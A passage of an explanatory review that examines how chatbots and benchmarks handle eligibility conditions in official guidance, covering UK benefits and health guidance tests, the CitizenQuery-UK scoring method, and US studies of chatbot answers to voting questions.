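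Without the code, GPT-4o asked many questions and did about as well as guessing. It often stopped asking before it had enough information, or asked only about the user when a relative in the same household might qualify. ProADA did much better with a similar number of turns, but on the set designed to cover as many ways of qualifying or failing as possible, it found only 39% of the cases in which somebody was eligible. One of the researchers did the same task by hand on 39 cases and got 89.7% right, compared with ProADA's 63.3% on the full set.

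Some of ProADA's errors came from faulty code, which misdirected the whole conversation. It also could not recover when a user said "I don't know". A conditional answer would then be the obvious reply, but the benchmark accepts only "yes" or "no", and the models without code are told to make their best guess. GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer one might write better code and ask better questions.

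*TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) describes a chatbot that helps people choose from about 800 food pantries in Kansas. The chatbot separates a request into a location, which must match exactly, and other needs, which it checks against each pantry's description. If the user gives no location, it always asks for a postcode, city or county. This fixed rule is sensible because hardly any recommendation is useful without a location.

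The researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 artificial requests. With an ordinary text index, the recommendations met all the stated requirements in 64.2% of cases on average. With a graph that linked pantries to places and opening hours, this rose to 88.5%, and recommendations of pantries outside the directory fell from 10.5% to 2.1%. Even a strong model, GPT-5.5, improved from 72.2% to 97.9% with the graph.

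These gains came from retrieval, not the clarifying question, whose effect Hasan and colleagues didn't measure. The test also covers only the requirements that users state, while for official guidance the harder part of the problem is the requirements they don't mention. For example, someone who asks for a pantry open on Saturday could get a correct recommendation and still find on arrival that they need an identity document.

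### How much to say and how much to ask

A complete reply can become too long to use. With five independent yes/no conditions, a chatbot could list them or describe up to 32 combinations. The list is much shorter, but a list of all seven conditions in the department's manual would still be a lot for Ann to read. Asking questions keeps each message short, but she has to answer them and may give up before the end.

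There isn't much evidence on how many questions people will tolerate. Toles and colleagues combine accuracy and effort by dividing F1 by 1 + T/100, where T is the number of turns. Doubling the turns from 16 to 32 lowers the score by only about 12% if F1 stays the same. They chose 100 because their conversations end after at most 100 turns, so the formula doesn't reflect how users feel about being asked more questions.

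The quality of questions seems to matter at least as much as their number. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises two studies of search systems. People were most satisfied when they had answered a useful question, but they rated sessions with a poor question below sessions with no question. Participants could skip the questions, so a chatbot that refuses to continue without a reply might annoy people more.

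Long replies can also keep users from answering a chatbot's questions. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions, although nearly everyone had done so in an earlier study with other versions. Some hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they mattered. One chatbot tended to write long replies, sometimes with a question in the middle, and participants skimmed them for relevant information. Yet when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer replies. Users' stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will supply the missing fact.

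Even good clarifying questions can make people check a chatbot's recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with a chatbot that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its recommendations were designed to break a requirement that the user had stated. When the chatbot asked questions, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about.

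None of these user studies involved benefits or visas, where people may be more patient because more is at stake. But they suggest putting one useful question near the start of a short reply and stating the other open conditions with it. For Ann, the chatbot could write, "Do you get Universal Credit, income-related Employment and Support Allowance, Pension Credit or Housing Benefit? If so, you can normally claim as his partner, provided that the funeral is in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland." She then has both conditions even if she never answers. If she replies that she gets Pension Credit, the next message should repeat the condition about where the funeral is held, because she may be less inclined to check by then.

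## Tests of chatbots on questions from the public

Ann would probably type her question into a general chatbot without attaching a GOV.UK page. Several organisations have tested chatbots on questions like hers. Most of these organisations count all kinds of errors together, so it takes some care to work out what their results show about missing conditions.

### CitizenQuery-UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on questions from all 16 subject areas of GOV.UK, such as benefits, tax and driving. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions with expected answers. The language model Qwen 2.5 wrote both from the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. It also invented a persona for each question, with details such as the asker's age group, income level and UK nation. The researchers modelled the questions' style on online forum posts, mainly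 from Reddit, because models tend to write stiffer questions than people do.

The personas don't always fit the questions. In one published example, a persona under 18 asks how to get help from HMRC, the tax authority, with an employee's tax refund they can't afford to pay.

The tested models received the question and the persona but not the GOV.UK page, so they had to answer from memory. A small classifier first removed the replies that abstained. Llama 3.1, in its version with eight billion parameters, then split each remaining reply into single claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. If a reply makes C claims, the expected answer supports S of them, and the expected answer contains K facts, then:

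precision = S / C

recall = S / K, but never more than 1

The score is the F1 of the two. The table shows results for six of the models, tested without sample answers in the prompt. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in a reply beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
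| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.245 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

These six include the highest and lowest means and abstention rates of the 11 models. The classifier wrongly labels about 0.7% of valid answers as abstentions, so the true abstention rate could be close to zero for most of the models. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores aren't a reliable guide to current chatbots.

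Scores varied widely around the averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had one of the highest medians, and the spread of its middle scores implies that about three quarters of its replies scored above 0.85. Its mean was only 0.81, so the worst quarter must have averaged less than 0.5. Someone who asks a single question can't tell whether the reply is in that quarter.

### How a perfect score can hide a missing condition

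Majithia and colleagues marked each reply against an expected answer, which they treated as a perfect statement of the relevant facts. They had considered marking against whole GOV.UK pages, but a page can contain many conditional statements, such as one for people under 18 and another for people who aren't British citizens. The judge would have to work out which of them apply to the person asking. The researchers thought this would need a much more capable model and make the marking less reliable.

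But a person or model still has to work out which conditions apply, and in CitizenQuery-UK, Qwen 2.5 did this when it wrote the expected answers. Any condition it left out is also missing from the answer key. Three people twice reviewed a sample of 100 questions and answers, less than half a percent of the dataset, and the researchers used their comments to improve the instructions. They don't report how many expected answers were wrong or incomplete.

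The instructions also steered Qwen 2.5 away from the questions that matter most here by telling it to ask about "definite information only" and to avoid words such as "may" and "might". A model that followed this instruction would be unlikely to write Ann's question, which has no definite answer until she gives more facts. Some expected answers probably contain exceptions, because one of the sample answers in the instructions tells a learner driver to wait until 17 to drive on public roads, unless special rules on disability apply.

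The formula for recall causes a further problem. It counts the claims that the expected answer supports, not the facts in the expected answer that the reply covers. Suppose the expected answer to Ann's question contains five facts:

- The payment helps with funeral costs.
- It covers burial and cremation fees.
- It can include up to £1,000 for other costs, such as the coffin.
- The partner of the person who died can claim it.
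- The claimant must get a qualifying benefit.

A chatbot replies that the payment helps with funeral costs, covers burial fees, covers cremation fees, can include up to £1,000 for other costs, can help pay for the coffin, and is open to Ann as his partner. The first four facts support all six claims, so precision is 6/6. Recall would be 6/5, but the formula caps it at 1. The reply scores 1.0 even though it never mentions the benefit that decides whether Ann can get the money.

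If recall counted the facts covered, it would be 4/5 and the score would be 0.89, which is still high for a reply that could leave her with the bill. Under the actual definition of recall, the reply scores 1. If the chatbot correctly adds that the funeral must be in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland, the reply becomes more useful, but its score falls to 0.92 because the expected answer doesn't contain this condition and precision drops to 6/7.

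Majithia and colleagues split the expected answers and the replies into claims in the same way, which they expect to cancel out any bias. In the example, this might split the second and third facts into two each, giving the expected answer seven facts and lowering recall to 6/7. However, the models' actual replies were long enough to reach the cap. If an expected answer has ten facts, an average reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 makes about 27 claims. To score 0.87, at least 21 of them must count as supported, more than twice the number of facts, so recall is 1 whatever the reply leaves out.

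It isn't clear how ten facts can support 21 claims. One fact can support several narrower claims, as in Ann's example. Some claims may repeat each other, though the researchers rarely found repetition when they checked outputs by hand. The judge, Llama 3.1, may also have accepted claims that the expected answer doesn't contain. It is a small model, and the researchers report only that its verdicts differed little from people's in a sample of 100 outputs.

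When Majithia and colleagues ran the test again with three sample answers in the prompt, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by up to 0.045. A shorter reply can score lower even if it contains no false claim, because it is less likely to reach the cap, so its omissions are more likely to count. The Open Data Institute, the British research organisation where Majithia works, nevertheless presented the lower scores as a loss of accuracy when models have to be concise.

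The scoring can also exclude replies that handle conditions well. The classifier counts replies that give "dual, opposing perspectives" as abstentions, a label designed for contested opinions. A reply that says "yes" under one condition and "no" under another could be classed the same way. So few replies counted as abstentions that this can't have changed the averages much, but a developer who wanted a chatbot to give both answers couldn't rely on this benchmark to reward it.

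### Four wrong answers

The Open Data Institute published four examples of errors along with the results, and they involve conditions in different ways.

In the clearest case of an assumed fact, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, the UK's system of personal tax returns, without asking about the charity's legal form. The legal form determines which return the charity must send and when, so both the return and the deadline could be wrong. The right response was to ask, but a reply that only asked for the legal form would contain no supported claims, so the benchmark would score it 0 unless the classifier removed it as an abstention.

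The same model wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model dropped a condition about where the claimant lives or learned the answer from old text. Real users may leave out where they live, whereas the personas in this test always include a nation.

In the other two examples, the models added requirements that don't exist. GPT-OSS-20B told someone caring for a child whose parents have died that they could get Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who has died. It also wrongly ruled out anyone who receives other benefits for the child. A carer who believed this answer would not claim. Llama 3.1 said that a court order was essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which might lead a parent to pay for a court case they didn't need.

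A benchmark has to check that each condition in a chatbot's answer comes from the guidance, because a false condition makes the answer look just as careful as a real one does. A benchmark that simply rewarded chatbots for including more conditions would be no use to the carer.

### Public health guidance with and without options

Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) marked omissions more strictly in *Healthy LLMs?*. They work for the UK Health Security Agency, which publishes guidance on matters such as vaccines and outbreaks. They used another language model as a judge, which had to fail any free-text answer that omitted a key detail or added details not found in the guidance given to the judge.

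The full benchmark has about 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 687 official documents. The researchers also asked each model to answer a subset of 760 expert-reviewed questions without seeing the options. The models had no access to the documents or web search in either format.

| Model | With seven options | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
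| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 87% | 41% |

People with a search engine and about two minutes per question got 88% right. The best models did better when they could see the answer options, but no model scored above 74% without them.

One reason for the gap is that the options include the complete answer, so a model only has to recognise it. In Ann's case, the options might include "yes", "no" and "yes, if you get a qualifying benefit". A model could choose the third but write only "yes" when it isn't given the options. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between recognising that a question is ambiguous and acting on it.

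The gap is also wider because a model can't rule out wrong options in a free-text answer and has more room to add something false. Harris and colleagues had Llama 3.3 sort the errors into additions, omissions and contradictions, and concluded that omissions and contradictions were the main problems. An omission in this scheme can be the absence of any required point, such as a second symptom or a dose, not only a condition.

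The judge's accuracy on omissions is also uncertain. It was over 99% accurate in a check with 10,517 answers, but the researchers made those answers by inserting a correct or incorrect option into a template. The check shows that the judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is easier than detecting a single missing exception in a long, otherwise correct reply.

One of the published errors again involves invented conditions. The question was how soon someone can have the MenACWY vaccine, which protects against four types of meningococcal disease, if they have had a vaccine against one type at the age of 10 or over. The guidance allows any interval, but the model o1 answered that they should wait at least 12 months, or four weeks if they are at immediate risk.

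These models are also well behind current ones. On guidance written for the public, o1 scored 86%, compared with 71% on guidance for clinicians. People like Ann would ask about things closer to the public guidance, so the overall figure of 74% may understate how well even a model of that age would answer them.

### When the answer depends on where someone lives

The maternity grant is one of many cases where the rules differ between the nations of the UK. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, included several of these cases in a test of leading chatbots. Its staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of them by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that on questions where the nations' rules differ, several models gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. A widow in Glasgow who asked Ann's question could get an accurate description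 of the Funeral Expenses Payment without learning that she has to apply for a different benefit.

Full Fact reports these missing caveats separately from outdated answers, in which a chatbot presented an old policy or figure as current. Although timeliness is one of its five marking criteria, no criterion specifically covers missing conditions. A reply that ignored Scotland could therefore lose marks for factuality or for transparency, depending on the marker's judgement.

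Voting in the US is a larger test of the same problem, because election rules differ between states and often between counties. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They asked 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search available.

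Before marking the replies, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model flagged possible problems in the replies, and seven analysts then gave each reply one code. The table shows the results for the 900 English replies to the ordinary questions.

| Code | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
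| Accurate and complete | The reply is current and covers what the question asks | 71% |
| Incomplete | The main answer is right, but a voter who follows it could run into trouble | 16% |
| Outdated | The reply presents old rules or dates as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | The reply contradicts the reference answer, invents something, or presents a conditional outcome as automatic | 6% |

This study codes outdated facts separately, so it comes closer than the others to distinguishing them from dropped conditions. But a dropped condition can be coded as either incomplete or inaccurate. A reply that omits a required document is incomplete, while one that presents as certain a result that depends on that document is inaccurate. Both codes also cover other faults, such as vague wording and invented contacts. The study therefore gives no rate for dropped conditions alone.

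De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English replies, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could mislead voters in a way that affects their ability to vote. This figure is too low by their own definition, because they define an incomplete reply as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Including incomplete replies brings the total to 29%.

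GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete replies to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered each question only once per language, so small differences mean little.

### A fallback that appeared only on request

The most useful result for official guidance comes from Utah, where voters have to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot. In 2026, officials can still count a ballot without the number by checking the signature. This is an alternative route, like the one that lets some people claim a funeral payment through a mortgage loan.

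When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by post in Utah. Of the 36 replies, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained that the signature check was the fallback. Someone who had already posted a ballot without the digits could conclude from the other five that their vote was lost.

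So the models could usually give the fallback when the question pointed to it, but seldom mentioned it otherwise. They would have scored well on a test of direct questions about known exceptions, but voters who don't know an exception exists can't ask about it.

For each of four other questions, at least seven of 12 replies were outdated or inaccurate. The last column of the table classifies the errors that de la Fuente and colleagues describe.

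| State and question | Typical error | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania: will I be told about a mistake on my postal ballot? | A missing or wrong date on the envelope is enough for rejection, although a court ruled otherwise in 2025 | Outdated fact |
| Ohio: can I vote if I missed the deadline to change my address? | The wrong polling place, and an overstatement of what happens to a provisional ballot cast in the wrong place | Conditions simplified |
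| Arizona: how do I fix a signature that officials can't verify? | Five business days after the election, when the current limit is five calendar days | Outdated fact |
| Minnesota: which documents do I need for an absentee ballot? | The witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been allowed since 2024 | Outdated fact |

In three of the four, the models' main problem was outdated rules. A developer who saw only the totals might tell the chatbot to state more conditions, but Arizona voters would still get the wrong deadline.

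Differences between models may also help explain their errors. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete replies more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that all the models had trouble finding current information. The models ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. In each of these two states, at least one model could evidently find and apply most of the rules, so the others' errors probably had more to do with the models themselves. This conclusion is tentative because each percentage seems to be based on about 30 replies.

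### More omissions in Spanish

In Spanish, only 55% of replies were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. About 64% of the drop came from replies that gave the right main answer but left out qualifications or exceptions a voter would need. One yes/no question, much like Ann's, was "Can I vote by mail?" followed by the name of the state. The models answered it completely in 77% of cases in English and 42% in Spanish.

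The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so a lack of space doesn't explain the missing conditions. Some may be missing because the models didn't search the web. Only a third of all replies that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the models probably hadn't searched in those cases. Replies without sources were also more common in Spanish, at least for the questions with false claims. One in six Spanish replies to those questions cited no source, compared with about 3% in English.

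The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. They sent most questions through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. Each conversation was a single question, so no user could add a missing fact or ask about exceptions.

### Voting questions as people type them

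Another study of the same elections took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents its interim results. Innovating for the Public Good, the non-profit that Gardner founded, commissioned the study. By late October, the study had collected 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search.

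In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote got a stated fact wrong or gave an old version of it, and 5.9% could mislead someone, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

The main figure is close to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 12%, but the two measure slightly different things, and neither measures how often chatbots drop conditions. Gardner's figure combines outdated and inaccurate answers. Because it counts errors in stated facts, a reply that contained only true statements but left out the one that mattered could count as accurate. The lower figure may include some omissions, since a voter can skip a step that the chatbot never mentioned, but the published results don't break that figure down further.

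*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the US public broadcaster NPR, reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to register, but the answer did not leave out a condition. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the story's findings, according to a summary of it by Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

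The services also abstained far more often than the models in CitizenQuery-UK. In Gardner's results, 14% of English voting answers and 32% of Spanish answers to the same questions were a refusal, an error or no answer. These figures combine refusals with technical failures, so they don't show how often a service declined to answer because it lacked a fact. Still, a low abstention rate in a laboratory test of a model may not hold for the product people use.

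A third study from 2026, States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, reports that ChatGPT and Google AI, despite improvements, failed to give complete and consistent answers to common voter questions. The two tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A link to the official page partly protects voters when a reply leaves something out, because they can check the answer there.

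Accuracy seems to have improved since early 2024, when a group of more than 40 election officials and AI experts rated 130 replies from five models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that the group judged about half inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful. Fortune (2024) covered the same workshop and reported that four of the five models missed Nevada's same-day registration, which lets people register when they come to vote, even if they have missed the ordinary deadline. The two years' results aren't directly comparable, since the questions, the models and the marking all changed.

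### Telling a dropped condition from an outdated fact

A single reply can contain both kinds of error, and one can look like the other. For example, most models gave the Arizona deadline as five business days, which used to be correct, but only for elections that included a federal office. A marker who knew only part of the law might think a model had confused two types of election, when it had in fact given an outdated rule.

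The surest way to find out why a reply lacks an exception is to save the passages the chatbot retrieved along with the reply. If the passages contain the current rule with its exception, and the reply leaves the exception out, the model dropped a condition. If they contain last year's rule, the source is outdated. If they don't contain the rule, the search failed. Majithia and colleagues couldn't do this because their models had no passages to work from. De la Fuente and colleagues recorded the sources each reply cited and sorted them by type. Researchers could use those records to check whether the cited pages mentioned the exceptions the replies left out.

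This matters for official chatbots too. The Open Data Institute reports that the UK government has announced partnerships with Anthropic and Meta that include pilots of AI assistants for public services. An assistant that answers only from current official pages should make fewer errors from old text than the models in these tests. It could still leave out conditions, and these omissions might make up a larger share of its remaining errors. We can't tell how well such an assistant would do from the results of general chatbots answering from memory.

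Asking the same questions every day, as Full Fact does, is another way to tell the two apart. When an agency changes a page, an error caused by outdated text should disappear once the chatbot's store of documents is updated, while a dropped condition should persist. An up-to-date copy of the funeral guide would probably stop a chatbot from suggesting Child Tax Credit to Ann, but not from leaving out where the funeral has to take place.
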